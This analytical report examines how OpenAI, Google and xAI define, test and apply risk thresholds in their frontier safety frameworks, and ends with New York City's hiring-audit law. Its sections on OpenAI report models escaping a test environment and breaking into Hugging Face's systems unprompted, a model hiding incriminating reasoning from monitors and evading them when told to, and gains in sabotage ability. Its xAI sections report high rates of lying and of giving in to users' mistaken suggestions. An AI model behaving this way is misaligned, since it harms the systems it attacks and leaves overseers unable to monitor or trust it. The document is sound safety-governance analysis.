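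OpenAI defines two risk levels for every category it tracks. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger, while one at the Critical level could create a danger with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a High model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It is also Critical if it can invent and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

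If OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity, it must secure the model against theft, guard against misuse before release, and guard against misalignment during large-scale internal use. For a Critical model, it must have safeguards even during development. OpenAI had not yet specified those safeguards, so it committed to "halt further development" until it had.

The 2025 revision both widened and narrowed what OpenAI tracks. AI self-improvement became a separate category. The safeguards against misalignment were also largely new, since the 2023 version had only one sentence on the subject, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary from 2025. But OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. The 2023 framework barred the release of any model whose risk stayed above "medium" after safeguards, so persuasion could in principle have blocked a product. OpenAI explained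 that persuasion does not fit its definition of severe harm. That is probably true, and the commentary supports the removal, but OpenAI wrote the definition itself.

OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a new list of Research Categories, which it studies without setting High and Critical levels. The company argued that nobody can study nuclear weapons development fully without classified information. It required tracked risks to be measurable, so it stopped tracking a grave danger partly because it could not test for it. OpenAI also moved long-range autonomy to the list, meaning the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough to complete a severe attack. It considered its account of this danger too immature for a tracked category, which left the ability without a threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, warned in *OpenAI Preparedness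 Framework 2.0* that the company's list of changes was incomplete.

OpenAI judges a model's help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, and its effect on AI research against the researchers' output in 2024. The High threshold for hacking has no baseline year, so if other tools had already removed the "existing bottlenecks", a new model with the same ability might not qualify as High.

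Rivals can also affect what OpenAI does about a model that has crossed a threshold. The clause that lets OpenAI relax safeguards after a competitor's unprotected release does not change the thresholds, and it requires OpenAI to share information showing that it remains more protective than the competitor. Under a less conspicuous passage, the company's Safety Advisory Group must consider the "baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it judges whether safeguards suffice, but OpenAI does not have to announce the effect. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and makes the final decisions, with or without their advice, though the company's board can reverse those decisions.

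### GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and for the first time treated a release as High in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had concluded from past incidents that severe harm by hacking takes three skills: finding advanced flaws, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up or avoid detection. To rate the model, OpenAI tested each skill separately and set a threshold for each test.

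GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests. It matched its predecessor on professional-level hacking puzzles. It scored 90 percent on a set of real web application flaws that OpenAI uses to measure consistency, while its predecessor scored 87 percent. It also completed 12 of 15 scenarios in simulated networks, compared with 8 for its predecessor. OpenAI had kept the earlier model below High because it was not consistent enough, so a difference of a few percentage points on the consistency test may explain why the two models were rated differently.

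OpenAI also had grounds for rating the new model below High. It considers success on all three tests necessary but not sufficient for the rating, partly because the simulated networks lacked the defenses of a hardened target. Irregular, a security company that ran its own tests, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a benchmark of multi-stage attacks. OpenAI still applied the High rating because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. This was more cautious than the framework required, since the framework leaves such cases to the advisory group's judgment and has no general rule that doubt counts against a model. OpenAI had also prepared for this result. It announced in December 2025, in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, that it was planning as though each new model could be High.

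The rating does little to define how good the safeguards must be. Hired testers spent 1,375 hours attacking the program that screens the model's conversations and found six universal jailbreaks. The UK's AI Security Institute developed one in about ten hours. OpenAI still judged that it had reduced the risk enough, because jailbreaks take effort and users who succeed still face monitoring and bans. The framework doesn't specify how often attacks would have to succeed for OpenAI to judge the safeguards inadequate.

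### "In conjunction with"

OpenAI did not apply all the safeguards that the High rating appeared to require. It had no system for internal use that met the standard for guarding against misalignment, and it thought it needed none. In a note in the system card, OpenAI explained that it had "recently realized" that the framework was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High hacking ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and it promised to make this explicit in later versions.

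| | Framework, April 2025 | System card, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Place of "in conjunction with" | In the description of the risk | In the condition for the safeguards |
| When OpenAI must guard against misalignment | In large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity | In such use only if the model also has long-range autonomy |
| Role of a lack of autonomy | One of several ways to show that the risk is under control | A reason that the requirement does not apply |

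OpenAI's interpretation can be defended on the grounds that a safeguard should respond to the risk that justifies it, and the framework describes a danger that arises when a model skilled at hacking can also act alone for long periods. The ambiguity also existed before it became useful to OpenAI. Ten months earlier, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had concluded that the safeguards "probably" applied to any model rated High in cybersecurity, but might also depend on long-range autonomy.

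The stricter interpretation still fits the text better. The requirement contains no condition about autonomy. An appendix lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims OpenAI can use to show that it has dealt with the risk of misalignment, and proposes tests of long-range autonomy as evidence. Under the appendix, OpenAI has to show that the model lacks autonomy, whereas the system card's interpretation lets it go ahead as long as it has no evidence that the model is autonomous.

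OpenAI would have struggled to show this. It acknowledged that it had no robust tests or threshold for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies, such as a benchmark of tasks performed through a computer's command line. The other evidence was mixed. Irregular's benchmark suggested that the model was poor at long, complicated attacks. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that it was still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours, and OpenAI took the network tests as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy". Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that it was much better at sabotage than earlier models and cautioned that such gains may weaken arguments that a model is safe because it is incapable of doing harm. OpenAI gave the model the benefit of the doubt on autonomy, although it had not done so on hacking.

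OpenAI had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for five months, but only after the fact, and it conceded that this would not have been adequate for the formal report on internal safeguards. Under the stricter interpretation, it would have had to improve the monitoring first or limit its own use of the model. Anthropic may have avoided a similar choice because of its footnote on insiders.

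The Midas Project, which tracks whether AI companies keep their safety commitments, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The law requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. The group argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It also said OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. A spokesperson said that its proxy tests had shown no long-range autonomy and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this (Nolan, 2026).

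Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, found the wording unambiguous. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which presents the Midas Project's side, reports that Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, did too. The 2025 commentary shows that a careful reader could disagree with them. The objection about timing is harder to answer. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, points out that SB 53 lets a company change its plan as needed, so OpenAI could have added the condition openly before it released the model. OpenAI had known since at least December that a High rating might be coming.

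California's attorney general could have tested the interpretation, but in February the office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Nolan's July follow-up mentioned no action by the state. Gallagher puts the maximum fine at $1 million per violation, which might not have changed much for OpenAI, then valued at $730 billion. Gallagher also notes that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a release.

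In May OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for its legal duties in California and the EU, as Anthropic had done earlier. The Preparedness Framework remains the basis for the company's decisions, including practices that go beyond the law. The new document covers harmful manipulation, which is close to the persuasion category dropped a year before, so legal duties seem to have led OpenAI to restore part of what it had removed. But having two documents may make it harder to claim that violating the Preparedness Framework breaks the law.

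### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, two OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had told them to target that company, and they were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could see their full abilities, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* from October. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released with a High rating, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model.

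Several safety experts thought the incident showed that the models were already Critical, according to *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already crossed its own red lines* (Nolan, 2026). Johnston thought a plain reading of the framework supported this, since the models had worked independently over a weekend and exploited unknown flaws. However, he thought OpenAI could object that the definition mentions flaws "of all severity levels", and the breach may not have involved the most serious kind. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if such an attack did not count as Critical, OpenAI had to explain how the threshold worked.

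OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the rating and promised a technical report instead. On August 7, it wrote that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High, not Critical. It later called Astra the first model it had designated Critical, which implies that the unreleased model in the incident had not received that rating. OpenAI gave no reason in either statement. The incident alone does not show that a Critical rating was warranted, because a successful attack on one company does not prove that a model can break into "many" hardened systems. But OpenAI had a reason to prefer the lower rating. It was already selling Sol, so a Critical rating would have meant that it had released the model without the safeguards a Critical model needs.

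The breach also revived the February dispute. Johnston argued that models which had operated alone for so long clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards against misalignment were. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that monitoring, one such safeguard, had focused on internal use of the company's best models and on their main training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools.

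The stricter interpretation might not have prevented the breach. The misalignment requirement covers "large-scale internal deployment", which may not include tests. Testers also have to remove some safeguards to measure what a model can do. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products at the time would have stopped the attack, which suggests that the company was less protected from its models in its own research environment than its customers were. A formal safeguards report on internal use might have drawn attention to that gap in February.

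### Astra

Less than two weeks after the Fortune article, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model that had played no part in the breach. It slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that used the model without meeting new security requirements, as Axios also reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI stated in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold.

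The evidence had grown in the meantime. Astra got a perfect score on a public benchmark that asks models to exploit known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. On this test, Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In assessments led by human experts, it also defeated the protections of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

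A company determined to avoid the rating could have argued that Astra didn't meet the definition, because the published results concern browsers and one operating system, while the definition requires "many" critical systems and flaws of every severity. OpenAI quoted the definition in full and still concluded that Astra qualified. It also investigated further after the first warning, when it could have stopped at "cannot rule out". Together with the rating of GPT-5.3-Codex, these decisions are good evidence that OpenAI has not consistently interpreted its hacking thresholds narrowly.

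The measures that OpenAI took that summer were expensive, but the Astra finding did not cause all of them.

| Measure | What prompted it | Cost OpenAI named |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for models intended for release | The breach | Two weeks |
| Hold on the largest planned reinforcement learning run | Higher safety and security standards after the breach | Delay until August 28 |
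| Monitoring of all such training and all tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol | Expanded monitoring after the breach | About 20 percent of the inference compute monitored |
| The same monitoring for every other use of Astra with tools | The August 7 finding | Included in the estimate above |
| Pause in Astra work below the new security standard | The August 7 finding | A "significant number" of workloads still stopped on August 18 |
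| Monitoring for misalignment when customers use Astra with tools | Preparation for release | "Significant compute cost", with no figure |

Inference is the computing needed to run a model, as opposed to training it. The share spent on monitoring varies considerably between kinds of work and is not a fifth of the company's total computing. OpenAI also mentions "great cost and delays" to its research from the new security requirements but does not quantify them.

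The breach therefore accounts for the two-week pause and much of the other expense, which OpenAI would probably have faced whatever rating it gave Astra. This made the rating easier to accept. The breach also made silence riskier, since reporters and safety groups were already asking why the models in the incident were not Critical. OpenAI still deserves credit for its conduct in August, but its incentive to avoid a Critical rating was unusually weak at the time.

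OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after the first announcement. In tests of jailbreaks meant to get help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and Sol refused 59 percent. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI at first limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. It also warned customers that the monitors would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

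Monitoring, the most expensive safeguard, became less reliable with Astra, the model for which OpenAI had made it universal. OpenAI reported that Astra has more control than Sol over its written reasoning, which the monitors read, and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. But most of the evidence comes from adversarial tests of this kind, and OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra breaks safety rules less often than Sol.

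### A standard written when it was needed

OpenAI's 2025 framework did not specify safeguards for a Critical model, an omission that *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted at the time. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. It had not published an update almost sixteen months later, when it found that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. On August 18 it wrote that it had spent the weeks since the breach defining stronger security requirements and starting to apply them, so it specified at least part of the standard after it was needed.

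The commitment to "halt further development" depended on that missing standard. OpenAI paused some of the work on Astra but let other training and tests continue if they met the new requirements. The framework's wording arguably allows this, since it requires a halt only until the company has specified adequate standards. But OpenAI writes those standards, so it also decides how long the halt lasts. If it writes them after seeing the model, it can choose standards it can already meet.

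Waiting had one advantage, because a standard written in 2025 might have focused on theft and misuse and paid too little attention to models that attack other systems on their own. The breach showed that such attacks are a practical concern. But OpenAI could have published an early version and improved it after the breach. Without a published standard, outsiders have nothing to compare the safeguards with. The framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk at both levels, but it does not specify whether refusing 91.5 percent of jailbreak attempts is sufficient for a Critical model.

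OpenAI has been rewriting the framework since August because models are reaching levels that it had only imagined when it wrote most of the text in 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It is also unclear how the company now organizes this work. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes this (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026).

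Two later OpenAI publications describe new practices but do not replace the old definitions. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, proposes that developers write a structured argument about risk before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI said it was still working on a framework for this. Such a requirement would apply whether or not a model had crossed a threshold, so a narrow definition of Critical would matter less. *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated November 18, arranges OpenAI's safeguards by stage, from research through internal use to public release. By early December OpenAI did not appear to have published a rewritten Preparedness Framework, so the April 2025 definitions of High and Critical remain in place, as does the disputed wording about autonomy that OpenAI promised in February to clarify.

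## Choosing which models to test and how hard: Google, xAI and OpenAI

A definition of danger has no effect until someone tests a model against it, so a company can reduce how many models are found to cross its thresholds without changing the thresholds themselves. It can test fewer models or weaker versions of them, look for fewer harms, put less work into elicitation, or count successes more strictly. Outsiders find these choices harder to spot than an edited definition, because companies tend to disclose them deep inside a system card, if at all.

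### What counts as a new model

Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google assesses the risks of a new frontier model when it first releases the model to outsiders. It reassesses later versions only if they have "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Google checks for this with general benchmarks of reasoning, coding and other skills, so those scores help determine whether it runs specialized tests for dangers such as cyberattacks.

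On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer before answering. The updated mode scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and found the model safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card (system card). Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on a new model. If so, users had access to an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor.

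The comparison overstates the jump, because the 31.1 percent is for Gemini 3 Pro without Deep Think. In November 2025, Google had announced 45.1 percent for an earlier version of Deep Think. A rise from 45 to 85 percent is still a material increase on any ordinary reading. The higher score doesn't show that the model had become more dangerous, since solving puzzles is very different from hacking or biology. But Google's rule depends on performance, because a large change in ability may undermine the earlier reasons for thinking a model safe.

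Google could also defend itself by citing its own text, which lets staff skip steps "where a previous risk assessment is still appropriate". The additional evaluations may also have been the reassessment the rule requires, in which case Google complied and was only slow to publish, but its two replies do not make this clear.

A product label can also delay publication of a model card. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, as an "experimental" model, and published its model card about three weeks later. The company said it had already tested the model for safety and that it publishes cards when a model becomes generally available. Delaying the card is a weaker form of narrowing than skipping the tests, but people were already using the model, and "experimental" describes how finished a product is, which has little to do with what someone could do with it.

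In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. That is relevant to danger, because a model weaker than one the company has already tested is unlikely to cross a threshold that the stronger one did not. OpenAI did have stronger reasoning models at the time. But a model can be weaker overall and still be better at one dangerous task, and a short card comparing GPT-4.1 with a stronger model on the relevant tests would have let outsiders check for this. In May OpenAI published some of GPT-4.1's safety scores on a web page. They covered areas such as refusals and jailbreaks but not dangerous capabilities.

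### Which version gets tested

The version of a model that customers use may not be the most dangerous one someone could make from it. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised to test versions fine-tuned for misuse, meaning versions trained further on the harmful task. In the 2025 revision, OpenAI tied this testing to the access attackers would have, so it now expects to fine-tune mainly when it plans to release a model's weights. Former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler pointed out that the company had left this change out of its list of changes.

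The new rule is easier to defend than leaving it off the list. Someone who can only send messages to a model can't retrain it freely, and OpenAI still tests versions that rarely refuse. When it released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it did fine-tune the larger one for biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version did not reach High. But someone who stole the weights of a closed model could fine-tune it in the same way, and OpenAI no longer promises to test in advance what the result would be.

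xAI, which makes the Grok models and also trades as SpaceXAI, offered Grok 4.20 in a single-agent mode and a multi-agent mode, in which several copies work together. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the company reports how often both modes refuse harmful requests. It reports the tests of biology, chemistry, hacking and manipulation for the single-agent mode only. Yet xAI credits the model's "multi-agent capabilities" with helping it reach state-of-the-art performance. If several copies also do better than one at dangerous tasks, the published scores understate what the product can do.

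### xAI's limit on lying

Few companies have set a limit as clear as the one in xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August 20, 2025). To deploy a system, xAI required "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". MASK is a set of 1,000 questions that put a model under pressure to lie. Testers record the model's answer, ask separately what it believes, and compare the two. xAI counts a lie only if the model's beliefs are consistent and its answer explicitly contradicts them, so evasive answers and inconsistent beliefs count in the model's favor.

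| Model | Version tested | Dishonesty rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025 | Without coding tools | 71.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast, September 2025 | With reasoning | 47% |
| Grok 4 Fast, September 2025 | Without reasoning | 63% |
| Grok 4.1, November 2025 | Thinking | 49% |
| Grok 4.1, November 2025 | Non-thinking | 46% |
| Grok 4.20, April 2026 | Single-agent, on a modified MASK | 27% |
| Grok 4.20, April 2026 | Multi-agent | Not reported |

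The 71.9 percent appears in xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated six days after the framework. According to Gallagher, xAI claimed that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. xAI's own wording is vaguer. It never mentions the limit in the card, and argues that the result does not "currently pose serious concerns" because it does not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. Yet it concedes that the model can serve as a general-purpose chat model, and gives this as its reason for running the usual tests. The framework contains no exception for coding models, so on a plain reading xAI broke its limit within a week of publishing it.

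A better defense would have been that the MASK score may not describe the model's honesty in coding work, because xAI ran the test without the software tools that programmers would use with the model. xAI did use such tools when it tested for dangerous abilities, because it expected them to raise the scores. But this defense would require a second honesty test with the tools, and xAI reported none. Gallagher also argues that loss of control may be a greater concern for a model that acts on its own than for one that only chats.

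A month later xAI released a model that met the limit with reasoning but exceeded it without. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), adding a short instruction to answer truthfully reduced the rate of lying from 47 to 21 percent with reasoning, and from 63 to 54 percent without reasoning, which was still above the limit. xAI's framework lists an instruction not to deceive among its safeguards, but the company reports that it did not explicitly include one in the instructions it deployed with this model. It advised developers who care about truthfulness to add their own.

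Grok 4.1 narrowly stayed within the limit, lying 49 percent of the time. (Gallagher calls this figure an honesty rate, but xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) shows that it is the rate of lying.) If the 1,000 questions are a random sample of possible ones, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so the test cannot establish whether this model would lie slightly less or slightly more than half the time. Both versions of Grok 4.1 lied more often than the older Grok 4, which lied 43 percent of the time, yet neither triggered any response, which shows how little a generous limit constrains.

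The limit was still in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which replaced the first framework in December. By April, xAI was using a "modified version" of the test without describing the modification. xAI listed the same 43 percent for Grok 4 as before, so either the change did not affect that model's score or xAI was comparing scores from different versions of the test. It gave no score for the multi-agent mode because the test has to override instructions that the cooperating copies need. That reason is technically plausible, but xAI still released the system without the score, even though its framework made release depend on it.

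xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), effective June 30, contains neither the MASK limit nor any other numerical threshold. xAI now relies on an overall judgment of whether the risks are acceptable. It was not rescuing a failing model, since its latest published score was well below the limit. Safety may not have lost much either. The commentary *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* had argued that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". But the number had let outsiders catch xAI exceeding its own limit, and nobody can do that with an overall judgment. The company still runs a version of the test. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), from August, includes results on "MASK-Rectified", which xAI corrected five days after publishing them.

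### Which harms the tests cover

A model cannot cross a threshold for a danger that its developer does not track. METR compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found large differences in what they covered. Google had a threshold for harmful manipulation, a risk that OpenAI had called persuasion and stopped tracking. Meta covered hacking and chemical and biological weapons but not automated AI research, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all covered.

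Coverage can also shrink within a single test. xAI disclosed in the Grok 4.1 card that its earlier refusal results came only from English prompts, although the test set contains six languages. The cause was a mistake in the settings, which xAI corrected. Another of xAI's limits required models to answer fewer than 5 percent of restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The filter used with Grok 4.1 missed 3 percent of direct biology requests but 20 percent of those that came with a prompt injection, a planted instruction meant to get past it. The model itself might still refuse a request that the filter misses. Whether such a system meets a 5 percent limit can therefore depend on whether testers use direct requests or prompt injections.

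Some tests provide little evidence about the harm they are meant to measure. xAI tests for manipulation with a game in which a model must get another AI to say a secret word without using the word itself. Grok 4 won 13 percent of games, Grok 4.1 won none, and Grok 4.20 won 8 percent. xAI concluded from the 8 percent result that Grok 4.20 posed no significant risk from advanced persuasion. A poor result at a simple game is some evidence of inability, but Grok 4.1's zero is odd because it performed about as well as Grok 4 on most other tests. The zero may reflect how Grok 4.1 approached the game.

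### How hard the testers try

METR found that seven of the twelve frameworks addressed elicitation, and xAI's was not among them. Companies are most tempted to elicit weakly when a low score frees them from extra work, but it is easy to do by accident. OpenAI gives an example in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, the coding model whose safeguards caused the dispute in February 2026. On a test of hard-to-find practical knowledge about biological threats, the older GPT-5.2 Thinking refused or gave a deliberately limited answer 30 percent of the time. If OpenAI had counted these as failures, the model could not have scored above 70 percent however much it knew.

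OpenAI counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, so that they do not make it underestimate the model's ability. This works against the company's interest in a low score, and it is the right way to measure ability because an attacker with a jailbreak may get the answers the model withheld from testers.

Outside testers can also push a model harder. Irregular, the security company that tested the same model, gave it up to 1,000 turns per challenge and restarted it when it gave up or asked for hints. A tester who stopped at the first request for hints would have reported that the model was less capable.

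Google thinks its tests for most dangers should err on the side of caution, because others may try harder than its own testers to extract dangerous abilities. Automated AI research is an exception. Google expects nobody to put much more effort into it than Google itself does, so it may use evidence of how much AI is speeding up its own work. This evidence could be better than any benchmark, but only Google has it.

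### How many attempts count

AI models do not give the same answer every time, so testers have to decide how many attempts to allow. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of completing a task on each attempt. With one attempt per task, it scores about 5 percent. With twelve, it fails a task only if every attempt fails, which has a probability of 0.95 to the power of 12, or about 54 percent, so it scores about 46 percent. If the threshold is 40 percent, the model is far below it with one attempt per task and above it with twelve.

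| Chance of success per attempt | Score with 1 attempt | Score with 12 attempts | Score with 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 11% | 15% |
| 5% | 5% | 46% | 56% |
| 10% | 10% | 72% | 81% |
| 20% | 20% | 93% | 97% |

A model with about a 4.2 percent chance of solving a task on each attempt can be expected to solve about 40 percent of tasks within twelve attempts, if every task is equally hard and the attempts are independent. A model that always solves 5 tasks in 100 and never solves the other 95 scores 5 percent however often it tries. Real tests fall between these cases, so converting between the per-attempt and twelve-attempt scores requires the results of the individual attempts.

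The better measure depends on the attacker. Someone who can try repeatedly in private, with little effort, needs only one success, which favors counting the best of many attempts. Someone whose failures might set off an alarm needs a model that works reliably. OpenAI used both approaches for GPT-5.3-Codex. On its hacking puzzles, it gave credit if any of twelve attempts succeeded, which measures peak ability. In its simulated networks, it counted a scenario as passed if the model succeeded at least once in sixteen trials. For web application flaws, it used the success rate of a single attempt, averaged over three runs, to measure consistency and the ability to avoid detection.

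These reasons are sound, but how the tests are combined also matters. A model must pass all three to be rated High, so the single-attempt test can keep it below that level even when the other two are lenient. A company that wanted fewer High ratings could add another single-attempt test without changing its definition of High. OpenAI at least published its method, so readers can see which choices raised the scores and which lowered them.

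### Models that stay inside the company

Google's rule for when to first assess a model depends on external release, though it also does parts of its assessments during development. If a model crosses a threshold for misuse, Google requires safeguards on its use only when it releases the model to outsiders. If the threshold is for automated AI research, Google also requires safeguards when its own staff use the model on a large scale. Waiting for release is reasonable where the concern is misuse by customers, because the public cannot misuse a model it has no access to.

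Requiring safeguards only for released models is less reasonable when models act on their own. The break-in at Hugging Face involved an unreleased OpenAI model, and no customer had requested the break-in. Google describes levels of ability at which a model might undermine human control, but calls them exploratory and sets no criteria for acceptable risk at those levels. Its framework would therefore require protection against theft for a model that was good at hacking, poor at AI research and available only to staff, but would not require safeguards on the model's use. Anthropic's risk reports and OpenAI's rules for Critical models do cover internal use. Under xAI's 2026 framework, the company "may" test a model again if it puts the model to riskier use in its own systems, but it does not commit to doing so.

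### The case against testing every update

Companies have good reasons for not repeating every test. When xAI first released Grok Code Fast 1, quietly under the codename "sonic", it deployed several new versions in response to users' feedback. It then promised improvements "in days rather than weeks". No laboratory trial, and few careful expert reviews, could keep up with that pace. Delay also reduces safety when the update fixes a flaw. Anthropic's experience with its three-month deadline suggests that frequent testing can crowd out thorough testing.

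xAI's own results support the claim that most such tests would find little. Grok Code Fast 1 did worse than Grok 4 in every area of dangerous ability that the company measured. It solved 22.5 percent of a set of hacking challenges, for example, and Grok 4 solved 43 percent. Grok 4.1 scored about the same as Grok 4 on most of these tests. A company that had skipped them for both models would have missed almost nothing about what they could do.

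A rule that looks only for gains in performance would have missed a good deal about how the Grok models behave. Grok Code Fast 1 lied far more often than Grok 4. Grok 4.1 gave in to a user's mistaken suggestion 19 percent of the time with thinking and 23 percent without, compared with 7 percent for Grok 4. An update can make a model less honest without changing its abilities. Tests of such behavior are also among the cheaper ones to repeat, since software can run and grade them.

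Skipping tests can also let risk build up unnoticed over several updates. Six updates that each improve performance by 5 percent may all look immaterial, but together they improve it by 34 percent. Google's framework does not specify whether staff should compare an update with the previous version or with the last version that had a full assessment. Only a comparison with the last fully assessed version would show the combined improvement. Google partly addresses this with alert thresholds, which are lower scores meant to give warning before a model can reach a dangerous level between assessments. It may also test more often if progress speeds up.

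Running a quick automated test on every update, and a full assessment when the scores change, would address most of the companies' objections. Google's written rule is close to this. The main question in the Deep Think case was whether Google had followed that rule, and outsiders could not tell from what it had published.

### How independent reviewers rate the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the same twelve companies' frameworks for the research organization SaferAI. They used 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and published all 780 scores with quotations and reasons. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have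 scored 54 percent.

The median score for analyzing and evaluating risk, the part of the review closest to testing, was 17 percent. The companies' best practices combined would have scored only 39 percent, the lowest combined score of the four parts. This suggests that companies lack both good methods and the will to adopt them. In governance, where other industries offer models to copy, the best practices combined would have scored 75 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it will tolerate.

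The absolute scores depend on a demanding standard that one of the reviewers, Siméon Campos, had helped to propose. Young frameworks would also look weak beside decades of aviation practice. The 54 percent is more informative because at least one AI company has already put each of its requirements in writing. The scores also predate the 2026 rewrites by Anthropic and xAI.

Anterola and colleagues propose that companies share a measurement procedure as well as minimum thresholds, which would take some of these choices away from each company. They think this is feasible for hacking, though with very uncertain numbers. For biological weapons, they found too little public evidence to set a defensible minimum.

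Reviews of this kind rate what companies have written. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and that documented commitments may not reflect practice. xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 with a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent. Four months later, METR's comparison listed xAI among the nine companies with conditions for halting a deployment.

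## Laws under which companies classify their own AI systems: New York City, the EU and California

Unlike a voluntary framework, a law can attach fines to a safety rule. But New York City, the European Union and California leave companies much of the decision about whether the law applies to a particular system or event, even though those companies would bear the cost of complying. The laws differ most in what happens when a company decides that it has no duty. A New York City employer doesn't have to tell anyone, while a company in the EU will have to write down its reasons and enter the system in a database.

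### What "substantially" means in New York

Local Law 144, which New York City began enforcing in July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by researchers at Cornell University and the Data & Society Research Institute. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year. The auditor calculates impact ratios, which compare how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If the tool selects 50 percent of the group with the highest selection rate and 40 percent of another, the second group's ratio is 0.8. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that it uses the tool.

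The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", a phrase the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had to define. Under its first draft, from September 2022, an employer met the test if it relied on the tool's output alone, gave the output more weight than any other criterion, or used it to "overrule or modify" conclusions drawn from other factors, as quoted in the National Law Review's *NYC Issues Proposed Rules for Its Automated Employment Decision Tools Law*. The second draft, in the department's *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022), deleted "or modify". Under this draft, an employer could let software adjust its recruiters' ratings without an audit, provided that the software neither outweighed every other criterion nor reversed the recruiters' conclusions. The department explained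 only that it had changed the definition "to ensure it is focused".

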